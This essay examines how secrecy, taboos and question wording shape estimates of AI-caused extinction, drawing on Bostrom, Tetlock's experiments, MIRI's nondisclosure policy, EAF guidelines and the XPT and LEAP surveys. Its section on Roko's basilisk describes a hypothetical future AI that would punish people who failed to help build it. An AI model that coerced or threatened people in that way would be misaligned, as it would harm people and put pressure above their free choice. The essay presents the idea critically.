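The usual argument for such rules is that some knowledge is dangerous. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. The genetic sequence of a lethal virus is an obvious example, but Bostrom also listed subtler ones. Talking about a weakness that is already public can draw an attacker's attention to it. Bad news can make people miserable. A vivid description can set off reactions that dry prose would not, and a true but irrelevant fact can make a bias worse. For example, people who saw a wheel of fortune stop on a high number gave higher estimates of the number of countries in Africa.

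Some of these hazards are reasons to restrict information for the sake of accuracy. If gory detail inflates estimates, leaving it out may help readers judge the risk. But reticence can also leave a subject unstudied, as Bostrom noted happens when serious academics avoid a topic for fear of looking like crackpots.

Bostrom surveyed possible harms without recommending secrecy. He thought the best response to an information hazard was often to do nothing, and warned that clumsy suppression tends to backfire. For example, *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright, became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

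### Forbidden questions

A secrecy rule based on weighing harms allows a researcher to estimate how likely a danger is and then decide whom to tell, whereas a taboo forbids even making the estimate.

In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) showed that people punish thoughts as well as actions. In one experiment, participants read about a hospital administrator choosing between money and a child's life. They thought less of an administrator who took a long time to decide, even if he chose to save the child.

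Another experiment tested reactions to what the researchers called forbidden base rates, statistics that would improve a prediction but that a community finds offensive to use. They told 199 students about an insurance executive who was considering six towns. In three of them, fire or burglary damaged 10% of houses each year, and in the other three, less than 1%. Some students also read that the high-risk towns were 85% Black and the low-risk towns 85% White. Students with liberal views on race agreed more strongly in this case that the executive should charge the same price everywhere, at 6.6 on a nine-point scale compared with about 4.8 when they were told nothing about race. They showed no such shift when the high-risk towns were mostly White.

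In a follow-up, 330 participants set a fire insurance premium themselves, and some learned only afterwards that the riskiest area was mostly Black. Of the 52 liberals who learned this, 27 cut their price, compared with 11 of the 88 moderates and conservatives. Liberals who had unknowingly used the statistic also became more eager to attend a rally for racial equality, which the researchers interpreted as an attempt at moral cleansing.

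However, in the first of these insurance experiments, liberals were no more likely than anyone else to dispute the statistics. They thought it wrong to use the figures even if they were true. So the taboo changed how people were willing to use a probability, but there is no sign that it changed how likely they thought the outcome was. Likewise, someone who finds it indecent to put a number on human extinction may privately consider it about as likely as other people do.

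Tetlock and colleagues came closer to measuring belief in an experiment with 225 students on "heretical counterfactuals". One was that if Joseph had not believed that Mary conceived through the Holy Ghost, Jesus would have grown up without a father and developed a very different personality. Students rated how hard it was to imagine the premise being true and the conclusion following from it. Christian fundamentalists resisted most, averaging 7.4 out of 9, compared with 5.4 for moderate believers. The fundamentalists did not especially object to the same reasoning about ordinary people.

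The fundamentalists' doubt that chance could have changed the life of Christ may simply follow from their belief that God planned it, although it looks like a taboo making an event seem less possible. Their anger at an author who claimed that chance could have changed it is better evidence of a taboo. No participant in these experiments was asked to estimate the chance of a future disaster.

### Roko's post

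In July 2010, a user called Roko posted an argument on LessWrong, the community blog that Yudkowsky had founded. Roko suggested that a superintelligent AI built to do good might punish people who had known about existential risk but had not given all their disposable income to reducing it. The threat would encourage donations and so get the AI built sooner. Roko thought the AI would particularly target people who had considered this argument, so that merely reading the post might put someone in danger. The idea was later called Roko's basilisk, after a legendary reptile that kills with a glance. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* points out that Roko was arguing that nobody should build such an AI, although many retellings present the post as an appeal for money.

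Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and its comments, and banned the topic for several years. His reasons at the time were that the post might give people nightmares and that thinking about such blackmail in enough detail might give a future AI a motive to carry it out. Roko said the post had already given nightmares to one person at the institute where Yudkowsky worked.

According to the Alignment Forum's *Roko's Basilisk*, the ban had the opposite of its intended effect. LessWrong's users had mostly rejected the argument, but they could no longer say so on their own site. RationalWiki, whose editors were critical of LessWrong, became the main source on the affair, and one RationalWiki editor took the deletion as proof that LessWrong's users believed the argument. In 2014 the webcomic *xkcd* mentioned the basilisk, and *Slate* called it "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment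 of All Time". IFLScience's *Roko's Basilisk* still advertises it as a banned idea that readers might regret learning about. But the first surge of Google searches for the name came only in late 2012, more than two years after the deletion, according to *Roko's basilisk*, an entry on a wiki hostile to LessWrong.

Yudkowsky later wrote that he had acted "very foolishly" in yelling at Roko and deleting the post. He said he had never believed Roko's version of the argument but had worried that some variant might work. Since he saw no benefit to anyone in reading about it, "its probability of being true was irrelevant".

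That explains why outsiders misread the deletion. A moderator who weighs harms should delete a post if

chance that the idea is dangerous × harm it would do > benefit of discussing it

If a post has no benefit, any chance of harm is enough to justify deleting it, so a moderator would delete a post with a one-in-a-million chance of being dangerous as readily as one with an even chance. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 1% chance that an argument of this kind works. If moderators delete all such posts regardless of merit, a deletion is no evidence that the argument works, and the reader should stay at 1%. But a reader who thinks moderators delete every argument that works and only one in fifty of those that don't will go from 1% to about 34%.

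Open discussion would have had some benefit, because readers could have seen why the argument fails. In 2014 Yudkowsky explained that an AI would gain nothing by carrying out the punishment once it existed, and that, as far as he knew, nobody on Earth knew enough about such an AI to be blackmailed by it. He wrote this with some reluctance and kept some further objections to himself, because he thought experts should not even explain why a dangerous idea fails, in case someone finds a way to repair it. A rule like that suppresses reassuring arguments along with alarming ones, so it can leave people more frightened than they need to be.

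Nobody measured whether the ban changed estimates. One LessWrong user wrote at the time that they were willing to take Yudkowsky's word for the danger because he knew far more about AI. But the researcher and blogger Gwern reported that only a few users seemed to take the basilisk very seriously. Journalists and critics who assumed that more did had little evidence apart from the ban.

### Research kept private by default

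The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which grew out of the institute where Yudkowsky worked in 2010, later adopted a much more deliberate rule. Its *2018 Update* (2018) announced that most new results would stay inside the organisation unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

MIRI was trying to develop clearer concepts for how to aim a powerful AI at a chosen task, and feared that the same concepts might help others build more powerful AI. It compared them to probability theory, which can't identify a cat in a photograph by itself but was central to discovering the methods that can. MIRI also thought its ideas were too undeveloped to help outsiders much, and that it would progress faster if it spent less time explaining them.

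MIRI's researchers had also been censoring their own thoughts. Many had noticed themselves avoiding ideas before they had considered whether those ideas could be misused. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared without a slow approval process. This is MIRI's own account, and it had no comparison group, but it shows how a secrecy rule might weaken a taboo by letting people consider ideas they know they won't have to publish.

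MIRI expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. It would be harder to recruit, collaborate, get scientific feedback and raise money, since donors would see less of its work. MIRI did not discuss how the policy would affect outsiders' estimates of AI risk. The policy mainly covered technical results, not the general case that AI is dangerous, which MIRI had made publicly for years. But MIRI also said that explaining its outlook was no longer a priority. From then on, an outsider who heard a high P(doom) from someone at MIRI could not easily tell how much that estimate depended on unpublished work.

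The secrecy could have made outsiders too pessimistic, if MIRI privately made good progress, or too optimistic, if its research was failing. The obvious test would be to compare estimates from inside and outside the institute before and after the change, but there is no record of anyone doing this.

### How to write about astronomical suffering

Some people in and around effective altruism work mainly on preventing s-risks, which are risks of astronomical suffering. DiGiovanni writes in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* that such suffering could come from deliberate cruelty, natural processes or the side effects of pursuing other goals. In 2019 the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), which specialised in this problem, circulated advice on how to write about it.

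Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019), in *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes*, worried that a reader might try to cause human extinction if they believed that the future will contain more bad than good, that people should do whatever they calculate to be best even if almost everyone objects, and that they should act on such ideas literally. The guidelines therefore recommended writing about practical ways to reduce s-risks without discussing how bad the future could be overall. They also recommended presenting opposing views fairly, promoting compromise, and adding context to any vivid description of suffering. Researchers could share riskier material privately.

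One reason Vollmer and colleagues gave for the advice about vivid descriptions was that such descriptions could distort readers' views of how likely particular outcomes are. This fits the experiments in which imagining an event made it seem more probable. But their precautions were one-sided, because their checklist covered the risk that an unsophisticated reader might come away more pessimistic about the future than the writer, but not more optimistic.

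*Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks* (Beckstead, 2019), a companion document, partly made up for this by advising people who write about extinction not to imply that humanity would be safe from astronomical harms if it survived. Nick Bostrom, MIRI, 80,000 Hours and several other organisations and individuals endorsed this advice. If writers followed both documents, specialists would say less about how bad the future could be, while everyone else would mention the possibility more often. Nobody knows which change had more influence on readers. Both documents also gave honesty priority over their other advice, and Beckstead warned writers not to treat ideas as more plausible than they thought they were.

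Neither document was public at first. Beckstead was a program officer at Open Philanthropy when he worked on the guidelines with the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), and Open Philanthropy gave EAF a $1 million grant the same year. Knutsson, a philosopher who had worked on s-risks at EAF's research arm, accused those involved of suppressing ideas and debate. A commenter on *Problems in effective altruism and what to do about them* replied that it was "very reasonable" to discourage people from trying to end the world. In its review of the year, EAF said that it expected the guidelines to increase major funders' interest in its work, and gave the grant as an example. It also admitted that it should have sought feedback more systematically and published the guidelines sooner.

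The written advice was much milder than censorship, since it allowed pessimistic conclusions and called for honesty. Still, a writer who hopes for a grant may treat a funder's recommendation as an order. The subject has not become taboo. The Center for Reducing Suffering openly advertises *Facing Up to the Worst*, a six-week course on s-risks, and welcomes sceptics to it.

### What silence means

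When researchers can publish freely, their silence is evidence that they haven't found a strong new reason for alarm, because outsiders would probably have heard about one. A secrecy rule weakens that evidence, and Bayes' rule shows by how much.

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that researchers have found such an argument, and then hears nothing. Call that starting probability *p*, and let *r* be the chance that researchers would publish the argument if they had it. If there is no argument, silence is certain. If there is one, the probability of silence is 1 − *r*. So after hearing nothing, the outsider should believe that

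chance the argument exists = p × (1 − r) / (1 − p × r)

| Chance that researchers would publish | Chance the argument exists, given silence |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1% |
| 50% | 5% |
| 20% | 8% |
| 0% | 10% |

With near-complete openness, silence almost rules the argument out. If only one such argument in five gets published, silence hardly matters.

Secrecy doesn't bias an outsider who knows how often such arguments are published, though it leaves them knowing less. If the outsider starts at 10% confidence that an argument exists, and the publication rate is 90%, they have a 9% chance of seeing the argument and becoming certain that it exists, and a 91% chance of hearing nothing and falling to about 1%. Their average estimate is still 10%. Bias comes from getting the rate wrong. Someone who hears nothing and assumes a rate of 90% when it is really 20% will be too calm, at about 1% instead of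 8%. Someone who suspects a cover-up where there is none will estimate too high, and continued silence will do little to correct this.

A secrecy rule does less damage when people know about it. MIRI announced its policy, so people didn't have to assume from its silence that it had found nothing. In early 2019, by contrast, readers who saw few articles about how bad the future could be had no way of knowing that EAF was advising specialists not to write them.

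The same reasoning applies to good news. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a convincing answer to some frightening argument exists. If experts would publish such an answer 90% of the time, their silence lowers that probability to about 9%. If they would publish it only 20% of the time, because they think even a rebuttal could be dangerous, their silence lowers it only to about 44%. An outsider who doesn't know that experts withhold rebuttals will conclude too quickly that nobody has an answer.

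The effect on P(doom) may be small. Suppose someone's P(doom) would be 30% if the alarming argument exists and 5% if it doesn't. Before they hear anything, their estimate should be 7.5%. Silence should lower it to about 5.3% under the open regime and 7.0% under the secretive one. Mistaking one regime for the other would therefore shift their estimate by less than two percentage points, although the error would be larger if the argument were more decisive.

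### Taking an insider's word

Secrecy also encourages outsiders to defer to insiders. If a researcher gives a P(doom) of 50% and says that some of the reasons are confidential, a listener can't check those reasons. Ignoring the estimate may mean missing important evidence, but accepting it also means accepting the influence of the researcher's fears and biases. Much the same problem arises when an insider says that the public would be less worried if it knew what the company knew.

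Insiders may also overrate their secrets. Bostrom quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that in a culture of secrecy, access to deeper secrets brings higher status, and that for many insiders this access is the main source of their power. Kantrowitz was writing about national security, and there is no direct evidence that AI researchers behave this way. If they do, people who can't see the evidence can't correct for the exaggeration.

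Secrecy can still be justified. Publishing instructions for a deadlier virus to let outsiders check a risk estimate would be absurd, and MIRI's fear of helping to build more dangerous AI was at least reasonable. The best-known failures may also give secrecy a worse reputation than it deserves because, as a commenter on *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* pointed out, nobody hears about censorship that works. The commenter said that a bot removed every post about Tesla from a large technology forum for more than a year before anyone noticed.

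For the same reason, case histories can't show how much secrecy and taboo affect estimates in general. They do show that a visible ban can make a weak idea famous, and that a private guideline can change what silence means without readers knowing. But people remember these cases because something went wrong or somebody complained, and none includes a measurement of anyone's P(doom) before and after.

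### Outcomes without a number

The most unpleasant outcomes may never get an estimate. Someone might put extinction at 5% and permanent disempowerment at 5%, find astronomical suffering too horrible or too awkward to think about, and report a P(doom) of 10%. In effect, they have given astronomical suffering a probability of zero, though they never judged it impossible.

Suppose people put the probability of extinction at 5% and leave out astronomical suffering, which they would have put at 0.1% on reflection. Including it would hardly change their total, but it could completely change their priorities. If they think astronomical suffering would be a thousand times as bad as extinction, its probability multiplied by its badness is 0.001 × 1,000 = 1, compared with 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 for extinction. By their own values, they have left out a problem twenty times as important as the one they are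 worried about. A few researchers could still make that estimate and discuss it among themselves under a secrecy rule, but nobody would under a taboo.

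## Tests of how question format changes the answer

The question and its format can each change the probability a person gives for extinction. Researchers call the procedure for getting these estimates elicitation, and its effect can be enormous, at least on people who have never thought much about the subject.

### Five percent or 1 in 15 million

The largest effect on record comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the XPT forecasting tournament. Alongside the tournament, the institute surveyed 912 college graduates, mostly from Britain and the United States, and asked them to answer in percentages. The median respondent gave a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI. Both figures fell between those of the tournament's superforecasters and its experts.

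The researchers then went back to the same pool of people with a different question. They first showed them ten examples of events with known probabilities. These included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning at some point in one's life (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median was 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. (Some summaries give 1 in 30 million as the overall figure, but it is for AI alone.)

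The overall estimate of the chance of extinction fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000, and the estimate for AI fell by a factor of 600,000. With eight billion people alive, the change in the overall estimate reduces the expected loss from 400 million lives to about 530.

In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Rodriguez and Harris (2024) interviewed the institute's research director about this result. Karger's explanation is that people who give a low probability often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. No discovery about AI could account for a drop of this size, so this is a very clear case of something irrelevant changing the answer.

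The result doesn't show what caused the drop, because the researchers changed the format and added the examples at the same time. Respondents were also answering for a second time, and some may have guessed from a list of tiny probabilities that their first answer had been too high. To separate these influences, researchers could randomly assign people to one of six versions of the question and use only their first answers. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* proposed similar comparisons.

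| | No examples | Common events | Rare events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | The original survey | 50% (coin), 17% (die), 1% (dying in a car accident) | 50% (coin), 0.0003% (lightning), 0.00001% (president) |
| 1 in X | The question alone | 1 in 2, 1 in 6, 1 in 100 | The follow-up survey |

The institute's two surveys cover only two of the four combinations in this table, and they differ in both format and examples. If people gave tiny answers in both formats after reading about lightning and presidents, the examples would be responsible. If they gave tiny 1-in-X answers even after reading about dice and car accidents, the format would be responsible.

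Karger described another test in which the researchers kept the examples but removed the lowest ones. Several people then chose the lowest number still on the list, which suggests that the examples influenced their answers, though Karger gave no figures. Karger thought these people might be badly calibrated, or might only be trying to say that the risk was very low. In the second case, they may never have believed either 2% or 1 in 30 million, but felt that extinction was very unlikely and looked each time for a number to match that feeling.

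### Anchors, floors and round numbers

Psychologists call the pull of the examples anchoring. People start from whatever number is at hand and adjust it, usually by too little. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, describes a test with about 180 people on training courses. They judged how many Muslims the 2011 census had counted in England and Wales (the answer was 2.7 million). Half first gave the probability that the number was above 8 million, then the probability that it was above 2 million. The others answered in the opposite order. People who started with 8 million gave higher probabilities on both questions, and this held across ten courses, with one exception. The first question gave them a large number to start from, though it was no evidence that the true number was large.

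Percentages may also anchor answers. Most percentages in daily life lie between 1 and 99, and 1% is the smallest whole percentage above zero. To express 1 in 30 million, a respondent would have to write 0.0000033%. Rethink Priorities (2024) reports that in an earlier American survey on extinction from AI by 2100, the median was around 15% but the most common answer was around 1%. The people who answered 1% probably include some who meant one in a hundred and some who meant "practically never".

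But crowding above 1% can't be the whole explanation, because people will write decimals for some questions. In the XPT's public survey, the median for extinction caused by AI by *2030* was 0.001%, also given as a percentage.

People round probabilities in their heads as well as when they write them down. O'Hagan asked course participants to imagine being a taxi driver who had to get a customer to Heathrow on a Friday evening. Some first gave a journey time they were 95% sure of not exceeding, and others first gave a time they were "almost sure" of not exceeding. Both groups averaged about 90 minutes. People seem to have interpreted both phrases as "very likely". If so, they are unlikely to distinguish 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 10 million.

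People who are offered a set of categories tend to spread their probability fairly evenly across them. O'Hagan asked how many medals China would win at the next summer Olympics. When "less than 60" was one category, it got an average of 7.7%. When O'Hagan split it in two, the halves got a total of 10.4%. O'Hagan notes that the sample was small, but the effect resembles unpacking and could influence any survey that offers ranges, including the one at Soares's Harvard talk.

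Research on how people *read* probabilities seems at first to contradict the XPT result. In *There is a 1 in 10 chance of catching Ebola*, Clelland and Haigh (2025) studied the 1-in-X effect, the tendency to judge "1 in 100" as more likely than "10 in 1,000". They varied the format and the severity of the outcome in two experiments with 1,318 participants. The 1-in-X format raised judgements of likelihood by about the same amount for severe and mild outcomes. Severity raised them separately, so people overestimated most when a severe outcome was presented in the 1-in-X format. The format did not affect whether they would accept a treatment.

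Readers judge a risk to be bigger when it is written as "1 in X", yet people who had to supply the X gave far smaller risks. The two findings are compatible because choosing a number reverses the task of reading one. Suppose 0.1% feels low to someone and 1 in 1,000 feels high, as one commenter on the institute's announcement suggested. To express "very low", that person would have to choose a risk well below 1 in 1,000. The 1-in-X effect could then lower the answers people give. Nobody has tested this on extinction risk, and an effect of ordinary size would explain very little of a 600,000-fold drop.

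Research on how people read risk figures isn't entirely consistent either. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) also reports that people find "1 in 20" riskier than "5%", but it reports that a smaller first number makes a frequency seem less risky, the opposite of the 1-in-X effect. It advises against asking anyone to compare 1-in-X figures with different values of X, and recommends giving the same risk in more than one format. An elicitor could likewise show a respondent who writes "2%" that this means 1 in 50 and ask whether they still agree.

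### Whether experts are affected too

The tournament's experts and superforecasters also gave percentages, so their answers might depend just as much on the question format. As of September 2024, Karger's team had not yet asked them the 1-in-X question.

In the discussion of the institute's announcement, one reader wondered whether an expert median of 2% might have come out as 1 in 50,000 if the researchers had asked the question differently. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, admitted that the size of the effect on the public had surprised the team, but expected it to be smaller in the tournament because most experts already had views on these risks and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The reader agreed, but replied that a smaller effect could still be large, since the public's answers had fallen by six orders of magnitude (a factor of a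 million). Superforecasters' answers might fall by three orders of magnitude and experts' by four.

Applied to the tournament's median estimates for AI-caused extinction by 2100, those guesses would lower the superforecasters' figure from 0.38% to about 1 in 260,000 and the experts' from 3% to about 1 in 330,000, making the experts the less worried group. The guesses are invented, but they show that a question format can create or hide a disagreement if it affects one group more than another.

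The XPT data don't settle the matter. Superforecasters' individual estimates of the probability of AI extinction by 2100 differed by a factor of up to 100 billion, so asking for percentages didn't confine them to whole numbers. The AI experts' median for 2030 was 0.02%, so they could write small numbers too. But the public could also do so, and its answers for 2100 still collapsed.

The employee's point about existing views is more convincing. Someone who has said "10%" in public for years is unlikely to write "1 in 30 million" after reading about lightning. But the 10% could still be inaccurate, because the person may have anchored on somebody else's figure long ago. XPT participants received earlier expert estimates as background, where these existed. Karger recalls an expert who based forecasts on a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, which puts existential risk from AI at 1 in 10 over a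 century, and a superforecaster who objected that this was one philosopher's opinion. Ord's figure could have served as evidence, an anchor or both, and the expert might not be able to tell which.

Only a test that varied the format at random would show how firmly experts hold their numbers.

### Why a tiny answer can be too low

The 1-in-X answer of 1 in 15 million is hard to defend, even though respondents gave it after seeing what small probabilities look like. Experts have put the chance of a large asteroid impact at roughly one in a billion per year, or about 1 in 13 million between 2022 and 2100. Not every such impact would kill everyone, but the respondents' figure also had to cover nuclear war, pandemics and AI.

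There is a more general reason to distrust tiny probabilities. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when an expert calculates the chance of a catastrophe, the result holds only if the expert's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose someone argues that the chance of AI causing extinction is one in a million. A listener finds the argument convincing but sees a 1% chance that it contains a serious flaw, and would put the risk at 1% if it does. The listener's estimate should be

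0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001

or about 1 in 10,000. That is a hundred times the original figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

A 1% chance of a serious flaw is not an especially harsh estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1% to 2% of the time, even though mistakes can be fatal. Even a correct calculation can rest on an inadequate model or theory.

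Ord and colleagues argue that when an argument implies an extremely small probability, almost any doubt about the argument raises the estimate. A flaw could also mean that the true risk is lower, but there is hardly any room below the claimed figure. Doubt lowers very high estimates for the same reason. Suppose an argument implies a 99.9% chance of doom. A listener who sees a 10% chance that the argument is flawed, and would put the risk at 10% in that case, should end up at about 91%. Estimates in the middle move much less.

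A sceptic can still defend a tiny probability under the formula by adding a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. If each argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, both are flawed only one time in 10,000, and the estimate in the example falls to about 1 in 500,000. The result also depends heavily on the risk if the argument fails, which the formula doesn't provide. A sceptic who would put the risk at one in a million either way has no reason to change their estimate. But a listener with a 1% doubt could accept 1 in 15 million only if the risk given a flawed argument were below about 1 in 150,000, and few people could claim to know that about a technology that doesn't exist yet.

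People can also overestimate small probabilities. In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, written with the Forecasting Research Institute, Morris (2023) notes that people usually treat very unlikely events as if they had no chance of happening, but give them too much weight when asked to think about them. If so, asking for a P(doom) may raise it. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the published version of the XPT results, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that even skilled forecasters have a limited ability to predict rare or unprecedented events. So the public's 2% may well be too high, and its 1 in 30 million is very probably too low.

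### Small changes of wording

Much subtler changes than a switch from percentages to odds can affect specialists' answers. In a large 2023 survey of people who publish at leading machine learning conferences, the research group AI Impacts gave each respondent one of three versions of a question about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| What would cause the outcome | Respondents | Median | Mean |
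|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

Extinction from losing control of AI is one kind of extinction from AI advances, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. But the specialists' median estimate for it was twice as high, which looks like the conjunction fallacy.

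The doubling of the median from 5% to 10% exaggerates the difference between the two wordings. Researchers like round numbers, so many answers are exactly 5% or 10%, and a small shift in opinion can move the median from one to the other. The means differ by only about a fifth. Chance probably doesn't explain the difference, because the same two wordings had already produced medians of 5% and 10% in the group's 2022 survey.

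Wording had a much larger effect on dates. In 2023, respondents gave even odds that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, but every *occupation* only by 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should have been close together. AI has since advanced far faster than either forecast implied, but the 69-year gap is still good evidence that experts' answers depend on the wording of the question.

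A report of the survey can also mislead by giving only the median or only the mean. For example, if five researchers answer 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 15% and 60%, their median is 5% and their mean is 16.2%, the same figures as in the first row of the table. Both are correct. The median describes the researcher in the middle, while the mean depends heavily on the highest answers. Without the 60% answer, the mean would be 5.3%.

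The floor at 1% affects the mean less than the median. Suppose 90 people in a hundred believe the risk is one in a million but write 1%, and the other ten believe it is 10% and write that. Rounding raises the median ten-thousandfold, from one in a million to 1%, but less than doubles the mean, from 1% to 1.9%. If a survey reports only one of these figures, readers may miss a distortion that the other might reveal.

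Respondents may also answer an easier question than the one asked. In the XPT, extinction meant that no more than about 5,000 people survived. A commenter on Morris's post suspected that many forecasters were instead picturing the loss of 99% of humanity or a little more. A 99% loss would leave 80 million people alive. If the commenter is right, the forecasters' estimates are too high for the question they were asked. Polls with verbal answers are even less precise. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 44% of respondents thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would cause the end of the human race, but the poll set no deadline, so this result can't be converted into a probability by 2100.

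### A forecast of other people's opinions

Even specialists in elicitation can misinterpret the numbers they collect. In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public that it plans to continue through 2028. An early wave described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. The institute first reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario, in which AI would, among other things, outperform any human software engineer, a 23% chance.

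The experts had estimated what percentage of LEAP panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that the world most closely matched each scenario, not the probability of the scenario itself. After readers pointed this out, the institute corrected its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

The two quantities can be far apart. Suppose a panellist expects 85% of colleagues to choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and 20% to choose it even if it isn't. If *p* is the panellist's own probability of rapid progress, the best answer under the scoring rule LEAP uses, which penalises squared errors, is

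p × 85% + (1 − p) × 20%

Someone who sees a 23% chance of rapid progress should therefore answer 35%, and someone who answers 23% should believe the chance is only about 5%. But a panellist who believed the chance was 23% would also answer 23% if they misread the question and gave their own probability. At least one panellist later admitted to misreading it. The institute dropped another question, about students' use of AI, because so many people had misunderstood it.

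The institute sensibly asked the question this way because people may still disagree in 2030 about how rapid progress has been, whereas anyone can count the panel's votes and score the forecasts. Karger also argued that the question separates a stubborn panellist's own opinion from what they expect colleagues to say. It can't do this on its own, because an answer of 50% could come from someone unsure about AI or from someone who is sure about AI but thinks the panel will vote at random.

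The choice of scenarios also affects the answers. Even the slow scenario had household robots making coffee and loading dishwashers in some homes by the end of 2030. Panellists who expected less could only choose "slow" as the nearest match, so choosing it doesn't mean they expected it to come true. And because people tend to spread their answers across the options, offering three ambitious scenarios may raise forecasts.

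The first three waves concerned AI's progress and its effects on work, science and society, not extinction. The institute usually studies catastrophic risks in separate projects but has said that later waves will include some questions about them. Critics of the scenario question suggested asking panellists first for their own probability, then for the panel's likely verdict under each scenario. The first answer could never be scored, but it would be the number that most readers thought they were getting.

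## Comparisons between safety researchers, other experts and forecasters

Some groups give far higher estimates than others on identically worded questions. In the best-known example, from the XPT, AI experts gave a median of 3% for human extinction caused by AI by 2100, while superforecasters gave 0.38%. Superforecasters have a record of accuracy and less of a stake in the subject, which are reasons to suspect that the experts exaggerate, though that conclusion looks weaker now than it did in 2022.

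### How the tournament worked

The XPT ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. The Forecasting Research Institute's full report lists 80 experts, which leaves 89 superforecasters. The experts were divided by field: 32 on AI, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear weapons, 9 on climate change and 15 who study risks to humanity in general. A summary that Rose Hadshar co-wrote with the institute gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but it also reports answers from 88 superforecasters, so the two numbers have evidently been swapped.

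Participants first made their forecasts privately, then revised them in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters. In the third stage the organisers merged these into mixed teams, and in the fourth each team saw other teams' forecasts. Participants wrote more than five million words of explanation, and teammates voted on whose comments deserved cash prizes.

The organisers set money aside to reward accuracy on short-range questions in 2024 and 2030. Rewards for long-range questions could not wait until 2100, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Pavel Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had recommended. Participants predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and earned more if they came close. In a separate trial with 1,500 members of the public, people paid to predict superforecasters' answers were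 about as accurate as people paid for accuracy, and both groups were more accurate than people paid for neither.

However, the figures of 3% and 0.38% are participants' own beliefs, not those predictions. Karger explained in the podcast episode by Rodriguez and Harris that participants stated these beliefs separately and that no money depended on them. Hadshar lists incentives among the tournament's advantages over ordinary surveys, but those incentives did not apply to its best-known results, which are still unusually careful opinions.

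| Median estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction: AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| AI causes extinction: superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years: AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years: superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |

The experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters about only some risks. Both groups put extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids, at about 0.004% by 2100, but nuclear specialists put extinction by nuclear war at about 0.5%, compared with the superforecasters' 0.07%. The groups therefore disagreed about the risk for which there are few data. Fear and specialist knowledge could each explain this, because both can influence the judgement people rely on when they lack data.

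### Eleven orders of magnitude

The medians don't show most of the disagreement. It is easier to see on a logarithmic scale, where each step down divides the probability by ten.

| Steps below certainty | Chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | The most worried AI experts came close to this |
| 1.5 | 3% | Median AI expert |
| 2.4 | 0.38% | Median superforecaster |
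| 3 | 0.1% | All but two AI experts were at roughly this level or higher |
| 6.7 | 1 in 5 million | More than a tenth of superforecasters were below this |
| 11 or more | 1 in 100 billion or less | Lowest superforecaster above zero |

The two groups' medians are less than one step apart, while the superforecasters' own answers span eleven steps. Two superforecasters picked at random could easily differ by more than the medians do. This comparison excludes the people who answered exactly zero, which is a strange answer for a forecaster because under Bayes' rule no evidence could ever raise it.

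The 15 general specialists in risks to humanity were more united about 2100, with answers that mostly differed by a factor of ten to a hundred, but they were deeply divided about 2030. Perhaps this is because they all knew figures for the whole century, such as Ord's 1 in 10, while nobody had published a well-known figure for 2030. But very small probabilities tend to vary more widely on this scale anyway, and 15 people are too few to show which explanation is right.

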